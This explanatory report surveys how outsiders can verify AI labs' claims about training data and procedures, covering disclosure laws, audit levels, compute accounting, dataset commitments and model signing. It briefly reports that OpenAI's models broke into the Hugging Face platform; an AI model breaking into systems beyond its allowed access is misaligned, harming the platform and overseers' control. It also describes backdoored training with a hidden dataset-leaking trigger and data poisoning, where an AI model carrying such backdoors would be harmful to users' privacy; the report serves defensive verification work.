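# Verifying claims about AI training data and procedures without revealing them to auditors

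## What does a lab claim about its training, and why is it hard to check?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, usually in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each batch of text shifts the weights a little. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. People or other AI models then judge the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers, and the developer uses these judgements, called feedback data, to move the model towards preferred behaviour. Commonly, the developer first trains a separate reward model on the feedback data, then uses it to score the main model's outputs during reinforcement learning, which is training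 by trial and reward.

Labs, the organisations that train AI models, publish statements about how they trained them. Most labs keep the data and code secret, and many also keep the weights secret. An outside auditor therefore has to check these statements without seeing what they describe. Technical papers call the lab the prover and the auditor the verifier.

By 2020, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be falsifiable and open to evidence and argument. It recommended ten mechanisms for supporting such claims. Some were institutional, such as outside audits and the sharing of incident reports, and others were technical, such as audit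 trails (logs of each step in building a system), secure hardware and precise accounting of computing power. Training was only one of the paper's subjects, but it listed the sources of data and labour among the things an auditor might examine.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) narrowed the problem to very large training runs and considered how a government could tell whether a company or another government had broken agreed rules on training. Shavit proposed combining logs kept on the chips with repeating part of the run, and assumed a prover who would break a rule only if it could still appear compliant. That assumption is sensible for the whole subject because a check that works only on honest labs is of little use. It doesn't require thinking that any particular lab is dishonest.

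### Four kinds of claim

Claims about training fall into four kinds, and the documents that Anthropic publishes about its Claude models contain examples of each.

A lab makes a claim of inclusion when it says that certain data went into training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the technical document for Claude 4, which lists public internet text up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself.

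A claim of exclusion states that a lab kept certain data out of training or never collected them. According to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, the company's web crawler does not open password-protected pages and follows robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not visit. Anthropic's (2026) summary of training content for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar statement about robots.txt but adds "where appropriate". That qualification makes it much less clear what evidence would disprove the claim.

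Other claims describe a property of the data. The Opus 5 summary gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026. A lab might also state how many training examples it used, or that a text dataset contains no code for cyberattacks, which is close to one of Shavit's examples.

Finally, a lab may claim that it followed a procedure. Anthropic reports that it cleaned the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 using methods that included deduplication (removing repeated material) and classification. It also states that a written set of principles, a "constitution", guides how it trains its models.

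A lab can show that it trained on a document with evidence about that document alone, but to show that it left a document out, it has to account for all its training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes precision, whether the lab really used the data it disclosed, from recall, whether it disclosed all the data it used. Recall is very difficult to test without already knowing which missing data to look for. This matters because a lab can raise a model's test scores by training on the test questions without disclosing it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) treats this kind of undeclared addition as a separate attack from falsely stating that an example was withheld.

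The word "included" is also vague. An inspector who searches a dataset for exact wording will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. Shen and colleagues also point to evidence that models can reproduce a passage word for word when the training data never contained it in that form, so a verbatim match in a model's output does not prove that the text was included. A lab that claims to have excluded a text needs to define what counts as the same text before anyone can check the claim.

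Brundage and colleagues noted a tension between how easy a claim is to verify and how much the public cares about it. A claim such as "Every comparison came from a user who had opted in" is narrow enough to check, at least in principle. "We trained the model to respect privacy" is closer to what people want to know, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

### Why labs keep the evidence back

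Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have justifiable reasons for secrecy, including protecting commercial secrets and personal information and preventing others from misusing their systems. They added that problems arise when these reasons become an incentive to evade scrutiny.

Labs have commercial reasons to protect more than the dataset. Even a service that only answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a document was in the training data would be expensive to run, and Shen and colleagues warn that it might reveal how a lab's training pipeline works. Model weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more copies undetected.

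Privacy is a stronger objection to opening the training data than to transparency in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared at the request of the state's governor, concludes that the vast majority of useful disclosures would not involve personal information, but it makes an exception for company-internal training data. Anthropic says the training sources that may contain personal data include material from users and crowd workers, as well as chats and coding sessions that users have allowed it to use. Feedback data often come from these sources.

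The California study recognises that transparency can expose vulnerabilities, but it holds that labs can publish general details about risks without undermining security. This seems right, but general details do not help an auditor who needs the dataset or the weights.

Copyright gives labs a different reason to withhold details about their training data, because a lab that truthfully admits to training on protected works gives evidence to people who might sue it. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to say little when penalties for poor disclosure are low and liability for infringement is high.

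Labs say little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers on their openness, found that they averaged 15% for disclosing the properties of their data, the lowest of any subdomain. Eight companies scored zero on the five items, which cover the size of the data, its languages, its subject areas, outside access to it and instructions for replicating it. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the industry as "systemically opaque" about training data. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a company could score well on statements that nobody had checked.

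### What an outsider can test

Labs usually publish claims about their training without evidence, and they have a strong incentive to report favourably on themselves. How much an outsider can check depends on how the lab released the model. Liu and Sharma distinguish three settings. When a lab offers a model only through an API (an online service that accepts inputs and returns outputs), outsiders can observe only its answers. An open-weight release also gives them the weights and architecture. Only fully open training adds the training data, procedure and settings.

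Questioning a model can fail to reveal that it was trained on a document, because training can leave traces of the document in the weights without the model ever repeating it on request. Some facts about training leave no usable trace. Shen and colleagues give the examples of whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it received the pay that the lab reported. They also judge that the high-level statistics California requires labs to publish are too general to verify with access to the model alone. They conclude that, for several policy goals, regulators would need the training data itself or would have to wait for complaints.

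Claims about procedure are also hard to check because different procedures can produce models that behave alike. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that a customer has outsourced, notes that a model's final behaviour does not by itself establish that the provider followed the declared process. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves a stronger result about claims to have used differential privacy, a family of training methods that add controlled random noise so that the output reveals little about any one person's record. The proof describes a training algorithm with a hidden trigger that reveals the training dataset when activated, and that no feasible amount of outside testing would find. Passing such tests therefore cannot guarantee that the algorithm protects privacy. The proof concerns labs that set out to deceive, so tests may still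 catch careless mistakes.

Shavit argues that an auditor can't, in practice, check a lab's claims by repeating the whole training run and comparing the results. The auditor would need the data and settings that the lab wants to protect, the repeat would take as much computing power as the original, and it would probably not reproduce the weights exactly.

### The four links in a full check

Suppose a lab claims that licensed doctors made all 100,000 of the comparisons on which it trained a medical model. In each comparison, a doctor read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. A full check of this claim has to establish four things:

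1. The lab has fixed the data record, so that nobody can change it later without detection.
2. The record has the claimed property, which here means that doctors made the comparisons.
3. The training used that record and nothing else.
4. The model now in use is the one that came out of that training.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. A lab that has not fixed the record can show the auditor a clean file that it assembled the week before. Even if the record is fixed, students may have made the comparisons. Technical checks are of limited help here because they tend to confirm where data came from, not whether the data are right. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report, where a program can confirm which website supplied the report but not that it is raining. Similarly, a labelling company's signature shows that the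 company delivered the file, but not who made the comparisons.

Much of the difficulty in the third requirement comes from the words "and nothing else". A lab could train on the doctors' comparisons as it said, then add a few thousand from another source. An explicit goal of Liu and Sharma's method is to rule out undeclared updates to the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggested a cruder test based on computing power. If a lab had much more available than it reported using on a project, an auditor would have reason to ask what the rest was for.

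People who use a model through an API cannot easily tell which version is answering them. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, observe that a provider could serve a cheaper version than the one a customer paid for. Proving which version is running is probably the requirement closest to a practical solution. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes such proof as technically tractable and commercially useful. It lists assurance about the training process as a direction for future research.

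The evidence must also show that each step started from the output of the step before. Balan and colleagues describe a pipeline that would do this from raw data through training to the model's answers, but they knew of no complete implementation in 2025. One gap they found was that current pipelines did not fully verify how raw data was prepared for training.

### The basic tools

A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. The string has the same length however long the file is, and changing any part of the file gives a different string. If a lab hashes its 100,000 comparisons and someone later reverses one doctor's choice, the new hash will not match the old one.

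A hash alone does not always hide the data. A single doctor's choice has only two possible values, so an outsider could hash both and see which one matches. A lab can prevent this by publishing a commitment instead, which is typically computed from the data and a secret random number. By Balan and colleagues' definition, a commitment reveals nothing about the data, and the lab cannot later open it to show different data. If a lab published a commitment to its comparisons on the day training began, an auditor who saw the comparisons a year later could confirm that they were the same ones.

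A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without seeing the rest. The lab hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. If the records are 100,000 comparisons, the lab can show that one of them belongs to the set by revealing it along with about 17 hashes.

All three tools help to fix the record, but none shows that the record has a given property or that the lab trained on it. A zero-knowledge proof can do more, because it proves cryptographically that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. A lab could use one to prove that every comparison in its committed set carries a valid signature from a registered doctor, without showing any question, answer or name. Allen and colleagues explain that checking a cryptographic proof of a computation typically takes much less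 computing power than repeating the computation. Producing the proof, however, can take a great deal of computing power.

A check is sound if a false claim passes it only with a small, stated probability. If 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons lack a doctor's signature and an auditor inspects 300 at random, the false claim that all of them are signed will pass about 5% of the time. If only one comparison lacked a signature, the same inspection would miss it 99.7% of the time. Because the probability depends on how many items are invalid, Liu and Sharma state the soundness of their method in terms of the number of invalid training steps. They give a separate bound for the case where the lab carried out the training run honestly but offered a model that did not come from it.

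The remaining two tools rely on hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. If a lab ran its training code on the comparisons inside one, its staff should be unable to swap any of them partway through. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware or by a named party, about which code or data was used. The processor could sign a statement that a program with a certain hash had read a set of comparisons with a certain hash, and the auditor could check the signature remotely. Both tools require the auditor to trust the chip's maker instead of the lab. Brundage and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers had already broken the assumptions behind some enclaves.

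## What must labs disclose today, and what can an ordinary audit confirm?

Two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, now require labs to describe their training data publicly. Neither requires anyone to check the description against the data. An auditor who has agreed to confidentiality can do at least part of this check, and several proposals from 2026 set out how far such an audit could go.

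### The European summary

The AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

Providers fill in a form that accompanies the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and the Commission intends it as a "common minimal baseline". They list their main data collections and describe their other sources. Large providers also name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, but they don't list pages or individual works. A newspaper can learn from this list that the lab scraped its site, but it learns little if its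 domain is missing, because the site may be among the other 90%.

The Commission's AI Office has enforced this duty since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, and order a company to correct its practices (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The Office made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

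These powers would let the Office examine training records, but the Act does not require it to check a summary against them item by item. Under recital 108, the Office should monitor whether providers have met the duty without making a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. A false summary therefore seems more likely to be discovered through a complaint or an insider. The Commission has opened a complaints tool for everyone and a separate confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

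### California's summary and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main provision, *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve things a developer must post on its website before offering a generative AI system to Californians. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be given in general ranges), whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

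The section doesn't assign anyone to check the summary and sets no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement and reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. The state could then act against a developer that published nothing or too little. Acting against a false summary would be harder, because someone would first have to discover that it was false.

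The summaries give outsiders little to test. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain, he treated the summaries as commercial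 speech, which the government may regulate more freely, because they help the public compare AI models on the market. He also cautioned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

The dispute makes more detailed public disclosure look unlikely in the near future. California defends the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions, while xAI argues that even partly describing its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Bernal left open whether the law demands more disclosure than its purpose requires. A summary detailed enough for outsiders to check would be harder to defend on both points. Confidential inspection avoids much of this conflict because only the auditor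 sees the details.

### How an auditor inspects a secret

Other industries have long let outsiders examine confidential records. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study the target's sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. Its members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends similar arrangements for AI labs. Auditors could work at the lab's offices or on monitored devices that the lab issues, and only some members of the team would see the most sensitive material. Contracts would make auditors liable for leaks, and their profession could sanction them. The full report would go to the lab's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

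Human auditors can judge things that no calculation on the data can settle. To check that licensed doctors made the 100,000 medical comparisons, an auditor could draw a random sample, look up the doctors' licences, compare the sample with contracts and payments, and ask some of the doctors whether they did the work. The auditor could also read the comparisons and assess how carefully the doctors made them. Contracts and payroll records are also evidence of whether users consented and what labellers earned, which Shen and colleagues gave as examples of facts that cannot be learned from a finished model.

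An auditor who checks a sample can find faults only in the records it was drawn from, and the lab usually supplies those records. If the lab kept a second file of comparisons elsewhere, an auditor could read every entry in the first file without discovering the second.

Interviews and whistleblowers help with this problem because employees may know about data that the official record omits. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions in practice, which may differ from its written policy. For the highest levels of assurance, they add protected channels and cash rewards for employees who report concealment. They also propose adopting a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

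### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

Copyright suits have already given outsiders access to OpenAI's training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on a protocol for inspection. The authors' representatives would sign a confidentiality agreement and read the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could not bring phones or cameras into the room.

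In a separate suit in New York, OpenAI gave lawyers and experts for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines to search its training data for the newspapers' articles. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results stored on one of the machines. The publishers' lawyers told the court in a letter that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names. Without these, the lawyers wrote, they could not use the results to determine where OpenAI had used the articles in building its models, and they had to redo the work.

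The lawyers added that they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested on the machine. It described the affected drive as a temporary cache and saw no reason to think any files had been lost.

On either account, the inspectors kept their work on equipment that the inspected company controlled, and a technical mistake destroyed some of it. The publishers' lawyers concluded that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets. Having OpenAI do the search would have saved them time, but they would have had to rely on the company to report what it found. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that audits be run in environments where the lab cannot watch or influence the tests.

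To get access, the publishers needed a lawsuit and money for lawyers and experts. They were also searching for articles they already owned, whereas an auditor checking a claim that a lab excluded certain data may have no list of items to search for.

### What each level of audit could establish

Audits differ greatly in depth, so a lab's claim to have "passed an audit" means little without details. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences explicit. The table describes each level, emphasizing what the auditor learns about training.

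| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about training | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The lab's own statements about its training processes | Tests within the time allowed found no glaring problem in one system | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, records of computing power | The lab followed its stated practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
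| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | The lab carried out no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Collusion, compromised monitoring or tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The lab kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Wholly new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in established cryptography |

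The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues offer "with very high uncertainty".

For claims about training data, the largest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor reads part of the data and assumes that it represents the rest. This sample can support a claim that the lab included certain data, or show that its cleaning process worked as described on the sampled files, but it can't support a claim that the lab trained on nothing else. An AAL-3 auditor would see all the data and could use records of computing power to look for runs the lab had not disclosed.

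AAL-3, however, goes beyond an ordinary audit because it depends on tools such as proof of training, which is evidence that given weights came from a stated procedure on stated data. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but thought that with significant investment they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively. An auditor using existing methods could therefore apply only the levels that assume the lab is not actively deceiving anyone.

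An accurate audit can still mislead people about the company if it covers only some of its models. Labs keep many versions of a model, including internal ones and versions tuned for particular customers, and an auditor may see only the best-behaved. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to confirm that they match. Even then, the audit's conclusion may soon be outdated, since labs keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes.

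The framework covers safety and security, so a lab could pass at a high level without anyone checking whether it had permission to use copyrighted books. An auditor could use the same methods of access to check this, but would have to include it in the audit's scope.

### Accounting for computing power

Unexplained computing power can point to undeclared training, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested in 2020. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a research group, set out a detailed scheme for accounting for computing power in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. The main aim is to let a company prove that it is slowing the development of more capable AI. An independent auditor would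 have to verify that the computing power it could see went where the company claimed, and that the company had no hidden computing power elsewhere.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would disclose its compute use. The company first logs every job on its chips, recording who was responsible, which chips the job used and when. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets. It then converts hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit, estimates how much capacity stood idle, and uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure.

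Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most are that a company could use outside computing power or label capabilities research as something else, and it could do either without explicitly lying. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) added that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal.

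An auditor could use such logs to check claims about data, for example by asking about any dataset they list that is missing from the lab's public summary. But a 6% error could hide a great deal of training. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand extra comparisons can take far less than 1% of a large lab's computing power, so a lab could alter the model's behaviour with undeclared feedback data and still publish totals that look accurate. The method is much better suited to finding a hidden pre-training run.

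### Can outsiders trust the auditor?

Auditors usually work for the companies they audit. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) calls this a serious conflict of interest and gives it as one reason to prefer cryptographic proofs. An audit firm that hopes for next year's contract, or for continued access to the lab's models, has a reason to be lenient.

Investigators can depend on a lab for free services as well as money. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free for its service, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The case shows that an outside investigator may be unable to afford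 the work without help from the company under investigation, not that METR's findings were wrong. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* reports more broadly that external evaluators are often short of resources and able to see little of how labs develop their models.

Supporters of audits accept much of this criticism. Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but they do not think this is enough, because letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require a waiting period when people move between labs and audit firms, and limit how much of a firm's income comes from one client. The income limit may be hard to apply, because other fields often set it at 10% or 15% of annual fees and there are few frontier labs to share the cost of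 an audit firm. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an official body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

California's legislature passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. At the federal level, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. They also leave in place the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and hire their own auditors.

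Labs have their own reason to distrust auditors, since anyone who sees the data or the weights could leak them. An auditor with several clients might also unintentionally carry one lab's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. That is a fair answer for documents and data samples but a weaker one for model weights. Some developers are therefore testing audits inside secure enclaves, though so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

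Of these problems, reliance on the lab's records is the hardest to solve with better rules for auditors, because a lab can give a false file even to an independent, well-funded auditor. Comparing documents, sampling logs and interviewing staff make deception harder, since the lab must keep more records and more people consistent with the false account. These checks work best during training, because a later audit depends on the lab having locked its records beforehand.

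## What does a published fingerprint of a dataset prove?

A commitment to a whole dataset can be only 32 bytes long, takes little computation to make, and relies on well-established cryptography. It ties the lab to a specific dataset but does not show what the lab did with it.

### From a million records to 32 bytes

Suppose a lab holds 1,048,576 feedback comparisons (2^20), each consisting of a question, two answers and a person's choice between them. The lab commits to them and later opens one as follows:

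1. It writes every record in a standard form, with the same fields in the same order. Without this, a trivial difference such as another style of line ending would change the hash of an unaltered record.
2. It adds a salt, a secret random number, to each record. Every record gets its own salt.
3. It hashes each salted record. These hashes are the leaves of a Merkle tree.
4. It hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and after 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root.
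5. It signs the root and publishes it somewhere that lets others confirm the date.
6. To open a record, it gives the auditor the record, its salt and the one neighbouring hash needed at each level. The auditor recomputes the path up the tree and compares the result with the published root.

The commitment protects only what the lab hashed. If the lab hashed the questions and answers but not the choices, someone could reverse every choice without changing the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which concerns tampering with audio training data, therefore hashes each sample's label together with its identifier and files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes each record's source, its licence and a fingerprint of how the developer preprocessed it.

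The salt stops outsiders from confirming guesses about a record, which would otherwise be easy for someone who already knew the question and both answers. This risk arises whenever the lab opens a record, because the auditor also receives the hash of the record next to it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, relies on the salt to hide the data and on the hash function to stop the lab from substituting other data. Each record needs its own salt, because opening a record reveals its salt, and a shared salt would expose all the other records to guessing. The salt does not protect the opened record, which the auditor reads in full. Zero-knowledge proofs about committed data can avoid that disclosure.

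To open one of the million comparisons, the lab sends the record, its salt and 20 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes of hashes. Doubling the dataset would add one more hash. The lab has to store or recompute the whole tree, which takes up only about 67 megabytes. An auditor who wanted to inspect 300 records would receive at most 192 kilobytes of hashes. The auditor could choose the records after the lab had published the root, so the lab couldn't replace a bad record once it knew which ones the auditor wanted.

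### What the date adds

A date is of little use if only the lab keeps the record of it. Ali and Cassioli (2026) note in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* that the administrator of a central registry can silently rewrite its history. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, such as a blockchain, the public log of website security certificates, or git, which programmers use to track versions of code. Git is the weakest of these, because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history unless other people hold copies.

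Ali and Cassioli built a prototype that writes the root and the time to a public blockchain. Anyone can register any root there, so an entry proves only that some account registered that root at that time. The auditor has to learn from another trusted channel, such as the lab's website, which account belongs to the lab.

A published fingerprint shows that the dataset existed by the publication date. The dataset may be much older, and the lab may never have trained on it. A lab could also register fingerprints of several datasets and later present whichever dataset fits its claim. Ali and Cassioli's system can list every fingerprint registered by one account, but the list would not include any that the lab registered under another account.

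### The 2020 scheme for whole training runs

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed an early version of this method that covers the training procedure as well as the data. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, was concerned with poisoning, in which an attacker slips crafted examples into the training data. Tests on the finished model are unlikely to reveal such examples.

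The developer builds a hash tree over everything that determines the result: the network's design, the training algorithm and its settings, the random seeds, the starting weights, a hash of each numbered training item, and the order in which training used the items. The developer then signs the tree's root. An auditor who later receives the data can check them against the tree, repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights. The tree prevents the developer from changing these records afterwards, but only repeating the training shows that the data produce the model. Berghoff assumed that the same inputs always give the same weights, which Shavit later considered unlikely for large training runs.

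Because repeating all of the training takes so much computation, Berghoff also described a partial check. The developer saves checkpoints and includes them in the tree, and the auditor repeats only some of the stretches between them, chosen at random. If the developer falsifies *a* of *m* stretches and the auditor checks *v*, the chance of missing all the false ones is about e^(−*av*/*m*). For example, if the developer falsifies 5 of 2,500 stretches and the auditor checks 50, the auditor misses all 5 about 90% of the time. Berghoff also found a more serious weakness. A developer could understate how much training took place in one stretch, and the auditor would discover this only by repeating that stretch.

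Storage is manageable for networks of the size Berghoff considered, about 134 million weights. Each checkpoint and its hashes would need at most 1 gigabyte, or 2 gigabytes if the training method stores extra information for each weight. A model with 100 billion weights would need roughly 750 times as much.

Berghoff claimed that the hashes disclosed during a partial check leak nothing about the data. But the scheme hashes the training items without a salt, so this is true only of records that nobody could guess. Berghoff also stressed that data can be false or malicious even when the commitment to them is valid.

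### The missing link to the model

Without a repeated run or a cryptographic proof of training, a lab could publish the root of its million comparisons and then train on none of them, or on all of them plus a second set. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its own system has the same limit, since it proves that records are intact but not that the training was carried out correctly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current practice lacks an efficient way to bind statements about training data to the resulting model. Liu and Sharma try to provide one by including a commitment to the data in the training run's log, so that auditors can later check any fragment of data that the lab claims to have used.

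Proving that a dataset excludes a record is even harder. With an ordinary Merkle tree, a lab can prove in a few hundred bytes that a record is included, but it has no equally short way to prove that one is absent. It would have to reveal every record or use a more elaborate proof. Even then, the result would apply only to the committed dataset, and the lab might have trained on a different one.

### Who signs what

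A fingerprint does not show where data came from, but a signature can show who vouches for a claim about it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes signed claims that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". If A lied, the signature is still valid, and the remedy is for people to stop trusting A. Signing a statement about its own training therefore makes a lab easier to hold responsible for the statement, but gives an auditor no new evidence that the statement is true.

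Companies have so far applied signatures mainly to finished models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature covers a list of hashes of the model's files, including its weights and settings, and lets a customer confirm that nobody altered them after NVIDIA signed. NVIDIA signs just before publication, but CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends signing both when training ends and at release.

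Google has tried the same approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. *Case Study* (2025), by OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that worked on the project, lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated model signing, but also calls the work there an experiment and describes a prototype. The signing format that NVIDIA and Google use can include datasets, but *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) listed details of a model's training data sources as a future addition.

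These accounts come from organisations that built or promote the technology. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) provides independent evidence of the limits of model signatures. Many people run compressed copies of a model, often made by someone other than the original developer, and a signature on the original does not show that a copy is faithful to it. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies in one popular format, Liu and Tsai found 198 suitable for study, and none of these recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly. This was partly inevitable, since the format has no field for the software environment. In a trial on four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files after supplying two details missing from the published descriptions. Compression is much simpler than training, so a description of a training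 run seems even less likely to be complete enough for this kind of check.

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI and their international partners released *AI Data Security*, guidance that recommends digitally signing data and tracking where it came from. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built Sentry, software that does this for datasets combining material from several providers. Each provider signs its own part. As training loads the shuffled records, Sentry keeps a running hash for each provider and compares it with the signed value at the end. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the software is honest, so it can protect a lab from data that someone altered on the way, but it can't show an auditor whether the lab itself cheated. Ali and Cassioli make a similar assumption and leave dishonest data owners to future work.

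Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, take the possibility of a dishonest developer more seriously. Their system, developed at Intel Labs, signs a record of each step from data preparation to deployment. Each record contains hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the steps in a chain, and a public log stores the results. The guarantee depends on secure hardware. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning small models, the prototype added less than 8% overhead to training.

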